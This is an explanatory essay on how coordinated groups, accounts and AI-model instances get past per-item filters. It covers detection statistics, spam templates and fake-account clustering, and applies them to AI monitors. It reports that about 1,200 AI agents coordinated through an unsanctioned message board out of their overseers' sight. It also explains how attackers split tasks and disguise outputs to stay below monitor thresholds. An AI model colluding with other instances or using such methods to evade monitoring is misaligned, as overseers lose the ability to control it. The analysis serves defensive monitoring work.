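# How coordinated groups get past machine-learning filters, and what this means for monitors of AI systems

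## What a filter judges, and three ways a group can defeat it

A filter, or classifier, is a program that scores an item and blocks or flags it when the score passes a threshold. Email providers use filters to catch spam, and social networks use them to catch terrorist videos and fake accounts. AI companies use them to check traffic to and from their own models, where the filter is often a language model itself and is called a monitor. Most filters judge one item at a time, such as a message, picture, account or conversation.

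When a filter judges every item separately, a group can defeat it in three ways that a single sender cannot. It can send many altered versions of the same forbidden item until some get through, divide its activity among many accounts so that none looks busy, or split a forbidden task into pieces that are each allowed. I use "group" loosely here, because one person with fifty accounts can do much of what fifty people can. Both are usually called a swarm, which means many people, accounts or running copies of a model working toward one goal while the filter judges each separately.

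### From score to decision

A spam filter estimates how likely an email is to be spam, and somebody has to choose how high that estimate must be for the email to go to the spam folder. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, shows that the obvious threshold of 50% can give poor results if only 0.01% of emails are spam.

Three quantities describe how well a filter does. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, which is a fact about the traffic and not about the filter. Take an imaginary mail service that handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are spam, so that the base rate is 0.1%. The same filter at two thresholds might do this:

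| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Spam caught | Spam missed | Harmless mail flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds respectable, yet at the low threshold eleven flags in twelve are wrong. The last column is called precision, and it follows from the other three quantities. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model monitors, computes it for whatever base rate a deployment is likely to meet:

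precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator largely determines the result. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how it applies to programs that detect break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that each day logs a million records and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Suppose the detector misses nothing. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. With one per 1,000, about 2% are, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to react to alarms at that point. The site's frequencies were assumptions, but the arithmetic does not depend on them much.

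So operators usually decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then accept whatever recall they can get within that limit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to stop people from coaxing dangerous information out of its models. Its developers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false positives stayed under fixed limits. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5% on a set of ordinary conversations. In a sample of real traffic, the system still refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. If nearly all traffic is harmless, that comes to almost 3,800 wrongly refused conversations per million.

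One way to loosen the constraint is to let a light filter make frequent mistakes and have a more accurate one check what it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a light classifier screens all traffic and sends only what it flags to a classifier that uses more compute. Because a flag from the first classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first can flag more freely, and in one version it sent on about a tenth of all traffic. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That is a large improvement, but the operator still has to set a threshold and let through mildly suspicious material below it, because most of that material is innocent. A group that can keep each of its items below the threshold is unlikely to be caught by a filter that judges every item separately.

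### Item, account, campaign

A filter can judge an item, an account or a campaign. An item is a single message, image or request. An account is whatever the service treats as one user. A campaign is all the items and accounts that serve one operation. The service has a record of every item and account, but it has to infer which of them belong to the same campaign.

Evidence can be clear at one of these levels and absent at another. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) gives an example. An account that changes its name is doing something normal, but a set of accounts that rotate the same names among themselves almost certainly is not, and inspecting any one account would not reveal the rotation.

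Measures such as recall also mean different things at different levels. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. If a filter stops only the last five messages of a fifty-message campaign, recall is 10% by message and 100% by campaign, though the forty-five messages that got through may have been enough for the sender's purpose. For this reason, Brown and colleagues also record how many turns the attacker gets before the first catch. Readers need to know what a recall figure is a share of to interpret it, and figures from different levels are not comparable.

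To judge a campaign, a service must group requests, and it can make two kinds of error. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requests a service can link, through account details, timing or routing, from the requests whose answers reach the same person or group. These two sets may differ. A service may miss an attack if it splits one attacker's requests across several histories. It can also mistake ordinary users for a coordinated group, and block them, if it combines requests from unrelated people.

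A filter's designers also partly decide what counts as a single item to judge. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for what the user typed and another for what the model wrote, and the second could not see the user's text. Some attackers exploited this by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that reads the question and answer together. Hired testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per query, with 2 in 226,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. These counts are too small to give a reliable ratio, but an improvement makes sense because the new classifier can judge the answer in light of the question.

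### Variation, account spreading, task splitting

*Variation* means sending many altered versions of the same content. Suppose a hobby forum bans a chain letter about a lucky cat. Members repost it with a lucky dog, then with a different number of days until the luck arrives, then as a poem. The forum's filter can identify the original letter but misses these versions. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on experience with Google's defences against abuse, calls them mutated inputs and describes underground services that tested and disguised malicious files for paying customers. Because the hidden content is already known, the natural remedy is better recognition. For pictures and video, that often means a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little.

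*Account spreading* means that one actor divides its activity among many accounts. Suppose a village baking contest allows one online vote per account, and a baker's brother votes from thirty. Even a perfect reader of individual votes would find nothing wrong, because the brother hides only the fact that the accounts share an owner. Services partly encourage this by limiting how much each account or internet address may do. Bursztein observed that these limits give abusers a reason to acquire more accounts and addresses, which they could buy on black markets. The limits still help, since accounts cost money, but they also shift the evidence from the behaviour of one account to the relations among many.

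*Task splitting*, which research papers usually call decomposition, divides a task into parts that each look harmless. Suppose some friends are planning a surprise party. One asks the guest of honour's sister which evening is free, another books a table for twenty, and a third orders a cake with no name on it. Neither the restaurant nor the baker learns about the party. This hides the purpose more thoroughly than disguising a chain letter does, because each part is an ordinary request that other people make too. Sun and colleagues build their argument about AI services on this point. They argue that when ordinary users send the same requests for their own reasons, no filter can pick out the attacker's from the current request alone, however well it reads it. A filter that blocks the request may turn away an innocent user, and one that allows it may give the attacker a necessary piece.

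The methods also differ in how much has to get through. Someone who wants a banned video online needs only one copy to survive, so uploading more versions helps, and a filter that stops 99 of 100 has still failed to keep the video offline. Splitting a task works only if every part gets through, and each additional part is another request that the filter might block. In the model that Sun and colleagues use, the attack succeeds only once the attacker holds all the pieces, so a single blocked request stops it, at least until the attacker tries again.

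Real operations combine these methods. The test attack that Brown and colleagues built splits a hacking task and spreads the parts over separate accounts, which hides both the purpose and the common owner. It still helps to consider the methods separately when reading evidence, because a better fingerprint doesn't help detect a split task, and a service that links accounts perfectly can still miss a reworded letter from a single sender.

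### Many people without a plan

Many altered copies of a video may come from people who are not working as a group. After a gunman broadcast an attack in New Zealand live on Facebook in March 2019, the company found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video in circulation. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, traced them to two sources. A "core community of bad actors" kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people, some of whom were sharing the video to condemn it, filmed a television with a phone, recorded their own screens or re-cut the clip for a website. Rosen wrote that they made the copies harder to match without intending to.

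Both kinds of uploader pose the same problem for a matching filter, which fails to recognise their copies. The difference matters to anyone who wants to act against the people behind the copies. Uploaders who worked together form a campaign, so finding one of them may lead to the rest, whereas finding the man who filmed his television leads to no one else. Because both kinds of uploader produce varied copies, variation alone is poor evidence of a plan.

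A plan doesn't prove bad intent either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. For example, activists can coordinate under their own names, and a person can run one fake account without coordinating with anyone. According to the same paper, researchers have become fairly good at finding coordinated accounts but have had only limited success at telling harmful coordination from harmless coordination. A filter that judges campaigns therefore still has the problem of false positives, and its mistakes may affect whole groups of people.

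### What an AI monitor screens

An AI monitor can check four kinds of material: requests, outputs, reasoning and actions. It can read requests before the model sees them, and outputs, sometimes while the model is still producing them. The reasoning is the "chain of thought" that many current models write out as they work towards an answer. Actions include the commands an AI agent runs, the files it opens and the websites it contacts. In an August 2026 technical report on one of its own security incidents, OpenAI describes checks on all four. Some of its systems block dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach the model, and in the company's own tests the same safeguards would have flagged high-risk outputs from a set of hacking exercises as unsafe. In its coding product, a second model can review actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. Other monitors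 examine reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs such as deception or attempts to get round safeguards.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Older filters, such as spam filters, never had this advantage because they had no access to the spammer's reasoning.

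Brown and colleagues describe the standard arrangement as a language model that reads the current context and gives it a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. This is single-context monitoring, which judges each conversation or agent run alone, however much material about it the monitor receives. Stateful monitoring judges an item together with stored evidence from earlier items, sessions or accounts.

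Whether that stored evidence would help depends on which of two problems the monitor faces. In the more familiar one, people misuse an AI system through many accounts. They don't tell the service their purpose, and they combine the answers on their own computers. The model's reasoning may reveal nothing either, because the model receives only one piece of the task at a time. The operator's main difficulty is working out which accounts belong together.

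In the newer problem, many instances of a model (an instance is one running copy, with its own task and context) act together without anyone having told them to. In July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, and OpenAI traced an earlier board of the same kind back to May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company knows the instances have a common owner because it started them all, and a monitor may be able to read their plan, if there is one, in their reasoning. The operator needs to know whether the instances are in contact and whether they should be. Contact alone doesn't show that something is wrong, because OpenAI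 also trains and sells systems in which agents are supposed to talk to one another. A monitor that raised an alarm at every exchange between agents would mostly flag intended behavior.

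## What mathematics says about many attempts and weak signals

A group gets many chances to slip past a filter, but it also leaves traces in many places. Fairly simple calculations show how much the extra chances help the group and the extra traces help the service. Both amounts depend heavily on correlation, meaning how well one item's result predicts another's.

### Eight hundred attempts

Suppose a filter catches 99% of the altered versions of a banned video, and a group uploads 800 versions. The 99% is invented, but Facebook found slightly more than 800 versions of the New Zealand video. On average, the filter would miss 8 of the 800. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 800 is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 99.97%.

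Now suppose that all 800 versions share one property, and that there is a 1% chance the filter can't detect it. If it can't, all 800 get through, so the expected number of misses is still 8. But the chance that at least one version gets through is only 1%. The catch rate and the expected number of misses are the same in both cases, so neither is enough to work out how likely the video is to stay offline.

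Real cases lie between these extremes because copies of one video resemble each other in some ways and differ in others. Copies filmed off a television with a hand-held phone tend to share the same blur and tilt, so a fingerprint that misses one will probably miss many of the others. A copy re-cut for a website may escape the same fingerprint for an unrelated reason.

One way to model this is to give each banned video its own miss rate. The rates average 1% but vary from video to video, and attempts with the same video are independent once its rate is fixed. The correlation is then a measure of how strongly a miss on one version predicts a miss on another. With a beta distribution, a standard choice for a rate that varies, the results are:

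| Correlation between misses | Expected misses in 800 | Chance of at least one in 800 | Chance of at least one in 1,600 | Average misses in 800, when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 89% | 94% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 34% | 38% | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 1% | 1% | 800 |

A correlation of 0.1, which most fields would consider weak, cuts the uploaders' chance of success from near certainty to one in three. It also makes extra effort much less useful, since another 800 uploads add only four percentage points. But when the filter does fail, it fails on more copies.

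Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in attempts to make language models answer harmful requests. They reanalysed other researchers' tests, which tried each of 159 harmful prompts many times on several models. For any one prompt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts followed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and so rose very fast. The average over all prompts rose much more slowly for most models, because a small share of prompts had an extremely low p and needed many more attempts. One model, Llama 3 8B, answered every prompt at least once within the permitted number of attempts, and its average rose quickly. An operator who knows only the average success rate of single attempts therefore can't predict what 800 attempts will achieve.

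Correlation has the opposite effect when a task is split into parts. If a task has fifty parts and each passes the filter 99% of the time, the chance that all fifty pass is 61% if the results are independent and 99% if they are perfectly correlated. Highly correlated errors therefore make a filter better at keeping a video offline but worse at stopping a task whose parts must all get through.

### Adding up weak evidence

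A service can also benefit from large numbers. Suppose a monitor gives every item a suspicion score. Scores for harmless items average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for items from a campaign average δ higher. If δ is 0.5, a typical campaign item scores above about 69% of harmless ones, which is far too low to justify blocking it.

The service can add up the scores instead of judging them one at a time. If N harmless scores are independent, their random ups and downs largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √N. If n of the items belong to a campaign, the total rises by nδ. It therefore stands out from an ordinary total by this many standard deviations:

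nδ / √N

Suppose a service has a million items, and 1,000 of them belong to a campaign with δ = 0.5. The campaign raises the total by 500 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5 standard deviations. Harmless traffic alone would produce a total at least that high about 31% of the time, so the campaign can't be detected this way.

Suppose the service sorts the items into 200 clusters of 5,000, using something that campaign items tend to share, such as topic or timing. One cluster ends up with 800 of the 1,000 campaign items. Its total stands out by 800 × 0.5 ÷ √5,000, or about 5.7. With 200 clusters, one could score high by luck. But a harmless cluster would reach 5.7 less than once in 100 million times, so the chance that any of 200 harmless clusters would do so is below one in 500,000.

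*Cluster detection in networks using percolation* (2011) treats this kind of search in general form. It uses a scan statistic, which multiplies each candidate cluster's average excess by the square root of its size and takes the largest result. This method is close to the best possible in many settings. The threshold for detection rises slowly with the number of places searched. According to *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (2010), a cluster has to stand out by roughly √(2 log M) when there are M separate places to look, where log is the natural logarithm. That is 3.3 for 200 clusters and 5.7 for about nine million.

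Detection in this example depends mostly on the clustering. If the service had sorted the items at random, each cluster would hold about five campaign items and stand out by 0.04. A service therefore needs to group items by something that the campaign's members share and most other users don't. Brown and colleagues built a monitor for AI agents that clusters across accounts for this purpose.

The calculation also assumes that the service knows exactly what harmless traffic looks like. The 800 campaign items raise the average score in their cluster by only 0.08. If 5,000 nurses ask innocent questions about drug doses that score 0.08 above the general average, their cluster looks just as suspicious. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) lists this among the limits of its detector, because seasonal change or a contaminated history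 can make the baseline wrong, which can create false evidence of manipulation.

Correlation among harmless scores hurts detection even more. If any two harmless scores in the cluster have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because the same news story prompted many of the questions, the total varies about seven times as much as it would if the scores were independent, and the 5.7 falls to 0.8. With a correlation of 0.001 it falls to 2.3, which is too low to be significant after the correction for 200 clusters.

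### How faint a signal can be

A service may not know how to cluster its traffic. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies how much it could still learn from the scores alone. The paper's model has N independent scores. Nearly all are pure noise, but a small fraction may have shifted upward by the same amount. The task is to decide whether that fraction is zero.

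Summing the scores doesn't help when fewer than about √N of them have shifted, which is 1,000 in a million. Checking the highest score won't reveal a modest shift either, because the highest of a million harmless scores is likely to be around 5. Donoho and Jin studied signals that are too rare to show up in the sum and too weak to stand out at the top.

Their method, higher criticism, grew out of a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and proudly reports that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many levels. At each level α, it takes the fraction of scores that are significant, subtracts the fraction α that chance would produce, and divides by the usual random variation:

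HC = largest value over α of √N × (fraction significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism is, in one sense, as good as any method can be. If N^(1−β) of N scores are shifted, with β between 1/2 and 1, and the size of the shift is √(2r log N), then there is a boundary for r at β − 1/2 when β is at most 3/4, and at (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is larger. Below the boundary, every test fails as N grows, even one designed with full knowledge of the number and size of the shifts. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without that knowledge. Checking only the highest score works equally well when the shifted scores are very rare (fewer than about 32 among a million scores), but needs a larger shift when they are more common.

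The boundary describes what happens as N grows without limit, and it is not a good practical guide even when N is a million. With 316 shifted scores in a million, the formula puts the boundary at a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. At that shift, though, the best level produces an excess of only about 0.6 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. The excess reaches nearly 4 when the shift is 2.5. In the earlier example, with 1,000 items and a δ of 0.5, the best level gives an excess of about 0.4, so higher criticism does no better than the sum.

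There is also a range in which the method can show that some scores have shifted without showing which ones. That might justify an investigation, but a service can't block a user on that basis. The theorem assumes independent scores with a known normal distribution. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), a later review, cites work that extends the method to correlated noise, but anyone using the method would still have to know the form of the correlation.

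### The square root law

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, often by slightly changing a photograph. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker considered a criminal who spreads hidden data over many pictures on a computer. Investigators have a detector that estimates how much data each picture hides, but it is too unreliable to prove anything from one picture. If they test every picture separately, they will get many positive results even from an innocent person's computer. Ker asked what they could learn by pooling the results, for example by averaging them.

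If the risk of detection stays fixed, the total amount of hidden data can grow only with the square root of the number of pictures. Someone with 100 times as many pictures can hide only 10 times as much data, and the safe amount per picture shrinks towards zero as the number of pictures grows. This follows from the formula above, where nδ is the total shift that the hidden data cause. To keep the ratio of nδ to √N constant, nδ can grow only as fast as √N.

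Ker's experiments, tens of millions of trials on a library of 14,000 images, fit the rule. Detection was about equally poor with 10 pictures when data filled 1% of their total capacity and with 1,000 pictures when it filled 0.1%. Similar reliability at a tenth of the density therefore required a hundred times as many pictures. Reliability improved quickly as Ker added more pictures beyond those numbers.

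The result assumes that the pictures all have the same capacity, that both sides know how many there are, and that the detector's errors average zero and don't depend on how much data a picture conceals. Ker found that the average error wasn't always close enough to zero. It was tiny on the main set of images, but on some other kinds it was 0.005 or more, and pooled tests of large sets then produced very many false alarms. A constant error of 0.005 hardly matters in a test of one picture, but in a pooled test it has the same effect as someone filling 0.5% of every picture.

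When a detector occasionally makes very large errors, an average of its results becomes reliable more slowly than the formula assumes. The detector in Ker's main experiment made enough of these errors that, if investigators relied on the average, someone with 100 times as many pictures could hide about 17 times as much data, instead of 10 times. Ker's other pooling methods did not have this weakness.

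Later work supports the square root law as a practical guide. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement with the law in tests of three hiding methods against four detectors. This time the tests varied the size of single images. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, distinguishes the rule of thumb from the formal theorems of the same name and calls the rule a robust guide.

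All of this applies to people who imitate normal data imperfectly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* shows that someone who could imitate it perfectly could hide an amount of data proportional to the number of pictures. It describes perfect imitation as unlikely for photographs, since nobody has a complete statistical description of them. Perfect imitation may be possible for requests to an AI system. If ordinary users also send every part of a split task, as Sun and colleagues assume, δ is zero, and adding up scores does not help detect the task, however many there are.

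### Ordinary users who look coordinated

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applied these ideas to campaigns that collect an AI model's answers through many accounts to train a cheaper imitation. Khilar assumed that the company selling access to the model can't link the accounts through payment or network data and has only the text of the queries.

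A square root law holds here too. Suppose 1.48% of ordinary queries fall in the area that interests the campaign, the share Khilar measured for mathematics in a public log of chatbot conversations. Over twelve weeks and about 20,000 queries, a campaign could add only about 51 useful queries to the roughly 290 that ordinary users would have sent before an ideal monitor with a list of the accounts to watch would probably detect it. Without that list, the limit applies to the number of accounts posing as interested users. It grows with the square root of the total number of accounts, and is about 14 for 100,000 accounts. These limits describe the best possible monitor under the assumptions, and real ones catch less.

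The main practical obstacle is that ordinary users also coordinate. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar argues that a campaign is detectable only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive harmless group in the same week. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in one week out of ten, a monitor that raises false alarms in at most 1% of weeks can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. If the two differ even slightly, the monitor can accumulate evidence over time, and halving the evidence per week roughly doubles the time needed to detect the campaign.

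Khilar tested several detectors on the chatbot log by adding a campaign of 50 accounts that each sent no more queries than a typical user. Higher criticism and other methods that combine separate scores for each account caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks, because no account was unusual by itself. Detectors that looked for accounts whose topics moved together caught narrowly focused campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But they also flagged harmless groups running a standard mathematics test from several accounts, in some runs as often as they flagged the campaigns.

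In those tests, the added accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts observed, a far larger share than a large company would face. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. The data came from consumer chat and used internet addresses in place of accounts, so the figures may not apply to business customers.

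### Why accounts can't be counted as people

The n in nδ/√N counts items, so the formula doesn't require knowing how many people sent them. Many other rules, such as one vote each or a daily limit per user, rely on counting people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to enforce such rules over a network. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.

In Douceur's model, participants in a network know each other only through messages. To tell whether two identities belong to different parties, a participant can rely on a trusted authority, test them directly, or accept the word of others. Without the authority, a direct test has to be a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing.

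If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone, someone with a computer a thousand times as powerful can pass as a thousand people. If the identities don't all take the test at the same moment, one computer can pass as any number of people by solving the puzzles one after another. Accepting recommendations is no safer. If a newcomer needs ten existing members to vouch for them, ten dishonest members can admit as many fake identities as they like. No large network meets the three conditions that Douceur concluded were necessary for the system to work: everybody has nearly the same resources, all participants test all identities simultaneously, and the required number of recommendations exceeds the number of dishonest participants.

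That leaves the trusted authority, which can be implicit. Douceur noted that a system identifying computers by their internet addresses in effect relies on the body that allocates them, and may lose its protection if the allocation rules change. Similarly, a service that asks for a phone number relies on telephone companies to make extra numbers scarce. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur did not say how an authority could ensure that each party gets only one identity. About half of the papers in the survey either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it.

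An AI company issues its own accounts, but it can't tell from that who is behind them. It can look for accounts that behave alike, as social networks do to find fake accounts, but this evidence is again weak and produces false alarms. The company is the trusted authority only for instances it started itself, which it can count exactly as long as its records are intact.

### Filters and senders that adapt

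The calculations so far treat the filter's miss rate and δ as fixed, but senders can change both by altering what they send. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change to it, and won't make changes that lose more than they gain. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and loses much more from blocking legitimate mail than from letting spam through.

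Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, using a common type of filter that adds up evidence from individual words. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first. When a simulated spammer with full knowledge of the filter added up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, designed on the assumption that spammers would do this, missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the first filter missed 408 and the second missed 164.

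The recovery depended on the second filter being able to compute exactly how the spammer would alter any given message, and on the spammer not knowing that this filter existed. When the researchers let both sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that made a message look innocent stopped doing so once the spammer used them. The spammer then dropped those words, and they began to look innocent again.

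Dalvi and colleagues admitted that in practice the two sides would be unlikely to know each other's costs and gains, though they thought rough guesses were plausible. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) called the assumption that each side has this knowledge unrealistic in security work, and noted that most later models had kept it. In their alternative, the filter's designer assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe, and uses them to work out which attacks are likely. The designer no longer needs to be certain about the attacker, but still has to come up with the probabilities.

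In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek also objected to the assumption of perfect knowledge, and asked what an attacker could learn by observing a filter's decisions. They showed that for a simple class of filters, an attacker can efficiently learn enough to get past the filter, and they demonstrated this with real spam data. More generally, a sender can learn something from every decision they observe. The table of 800 attempts assumes that the uploaders learn nothing as they go. If they can see which versions survive and tell each other, later attempts will succeed more often than earlier ones. Each account may have only a few failures on record, even though the group has learned from hundreds.

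### The numbers that theory can't supply

To use any of these results, a service needs to know how many items belong to a campaign, how far their scores differ from those of harmless items, and how strongly scores and misses are correlated. Small changes in these numbers can reverse the conclusion. The cluster that stood out by 5.7 would stand out by only 1.4 if it held 200 campaign items instead of 800, and by 1.1 if δ were 0.1 instead of 0.5.

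A service can measure the correlation among its ordinary users because nearly all its traffic is harmless. It has to keep measuring, though, because Khilar's index of how much harmless accounts moved together roughly doubled between two periods of the same log.

The values of n and δ are harder to find. A service can calculate them for the campaigns it has caught, but those are likely to be the larger and more conspicuous ones, so the figures will make detection look easier than it is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a test designed to study it, so the proportion of harmful items in a benchmark can't be used to estimate n. A service could run test campaigns against its own monitor, with n and δ set in advance, but those values would be the testers' guesses about what real groups do.

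## Records of spam and fake-account campaigns

Early spam filters judged messages by hand-written rules, such as a penalty for the word "Viagra", and later ones learned from examples of spam and legitimate mail. Other systems kept lists of internet addresses that had sent spam. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes how these lists worked well enough to drive spammers to botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one person's control. From about 2004, large campaigns went out through thousands of such computers at once. The sending address was then little help in identifying who was behind a message, so filters had to use something else that a campaign's messages had in common.

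### Fuzzy fingerprints and templates

One way to detect spam is to count copies of a message. Mail servers compute a short fingerprint of each message and report it to a shared database, which counts how often each fingerprint is reported. A high count means bulk mail, which is probably spam unless it is a newsletter people signed up for. A fuzzy fingerprint stays the same, or nearly so, despite small differences such as extra spaces or a different recipient's name, whereas changing one letter completely changes an ordinary fingerprint. Perceptual hashes do roughly the same for pictures as fuzzy fingerprints do for text.

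According to Pitsillidis and colleagues, spammers adopted template languages to get round these shared fingerprint databases. A template is a form letter with slots, which the spam software fills with random characters or phrases from a list. If a spammer sends a million identical messages, one fingerprint gets a count of a million. With three slots and 20 phrases for each, there are 8,000 versions, and each goes out about 125 times. With ten such slots, there are about ten trillion versions, so hardly any message goes out twice. A fuzzy fingerprint still matches when a letter changes, but not when every line has a new phrase. If its designers make it much fuzzier, unrelated messages start to share fingerprints.

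But a template also determines everything a campaign can send. Some of the same researchers had earlier counted almost 350 million messages from only nine templates in one campaign. A filter with those nine templates could have recognised nearly all of the messages.

### Inferring the template

Pitsillidis and colleagues obtained templates by running captured copies of the spam software on computers they controlled. They intercepted everything it tried to send and fed the messages to a program called Judo, which worked out a matching pattern in four steps:

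1. Find the pieces of text, at least six characters long, that occur in every message in the same order. These are the fixed parts.
2. For each gap between fixed parts, test whether the contents come from a list of phrases that the sample covers completely. If so, the pattern allows only those phrases.
3. If not, split the gap at punctuation marks and test the pieces. Treat whatever fails again as random characters, and allow any text of that type.
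4. Discard the pattern if it has no fixed text and no complete list, because it could match anybody's mail.

The test in the second step matters because a filter with an incomplete list misses every message that uses one of the absent phrases. It supposes that one phrase is still missing, and that this phrase is at least as common as the rarest one in the sample. If the rarest phrase makes up a fraction f of m messages, the chance of not having seen the missing one is at most:

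(1 − f / (1 + f))^m

Judo accepts the list once this chance falls below 1%. If f is 5%, the chance is about 38% after 20 messages and 0.8% after 100. If a later message contains a new phrase but otherwise fits, Judo updates the list.

In the most realistic test, Judo learned from one infected computer, and the researchers tried its patterns on spam from others in the same botnet. These are the results when each new pattern came from 100 messages:

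| Botnet | Test messages | Missed if the filter decides at once | Missed if it can wait for 500 more messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xarvester | 178,944 | 0.13% | 0% |
| Mega-D | 171,877 | 0.13% | 0% |
| Gheg (worst of six runs) | 207,207 | 1.13% | 0.89% |
| Rustock | 680,000 | 1.03% | 0.78% |

None of these patterns matched any of about a million legitimate messages. Patterns from an earlier test on Rustock did match a few. The worst rate was 1 in 12,500, for patterns that included the message headers. A new pattern was ready within minutes because an infected computer sent between 100 and 200 messages a minute.

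Filters that judged messages one at a time did worse on some of the same kinds of spam. The researchers trained a standard filter on more than a thousand recent spam messages of all kinds, but it gave 96% of the messages from the Waledac botnet its lowest spam score. A commercial filter at their university stopped all of the Waledac spam because it recognised the links. It caught only 7.5% of the spam from the Gheg botnet, which advertised medicines in German and linked through google.com.

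Judo performed worst on short messages promoting cheap shares, which contained no links and consisted entirely of phrases from long lists. It missed 45% of these when trained on 100 messages and 0.21% when trained on 1,000. The misses with 100 messages were mostly because it could not produce any safe pattern.

All these miss rates apply to botnets that the researchers had already captured. A Judo pattern is useless against any other spam, which is also why it almost never blocks legitimate mail. The researchers expected that spammers could easily cause serious trouble by giving each infected computer its own version of the template. They were less worried about spammers scrambling the text further, since it has to make sense to sell anything. An AI company can similarly read what its own models write at the source. But a language model doesn't fill in a form letter, so there may be no template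 to infer.

Varied copies were also normal in email attachments. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on a given day differed from the ones it had blocked the day before. A list of exact copies would therefore have missed nearly all of the next day's attachments. But most of the new files were variations of recent attacks, so a classifier that generalises well could still block them if Google kept retraining it. The figure covers only what Gmail blocked, so it leaves out any attachments that got through, which might include those unlike any recent attack.

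### Accounts that keep the same hours

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, looked for accounts that repeatedly did the same things at about the same time, since a single fake "like" contains almost no text to examine. They expected this pattern because someone running hundreds of accounts has a limited number of machines and internet addresses, and a customer who orders 10,000 followers by Friday sets a target and a deadline.

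Their system, SynchroTrap, ran on Facebook and Instagram. It reduces each action to an account, a time and an object. The object is either the internet address that the action came from or the thing it was aimed at, such as a page. Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same object and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts over a week is then:

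matched actions ÷ (actions by the first + actions by the second − matched actions)

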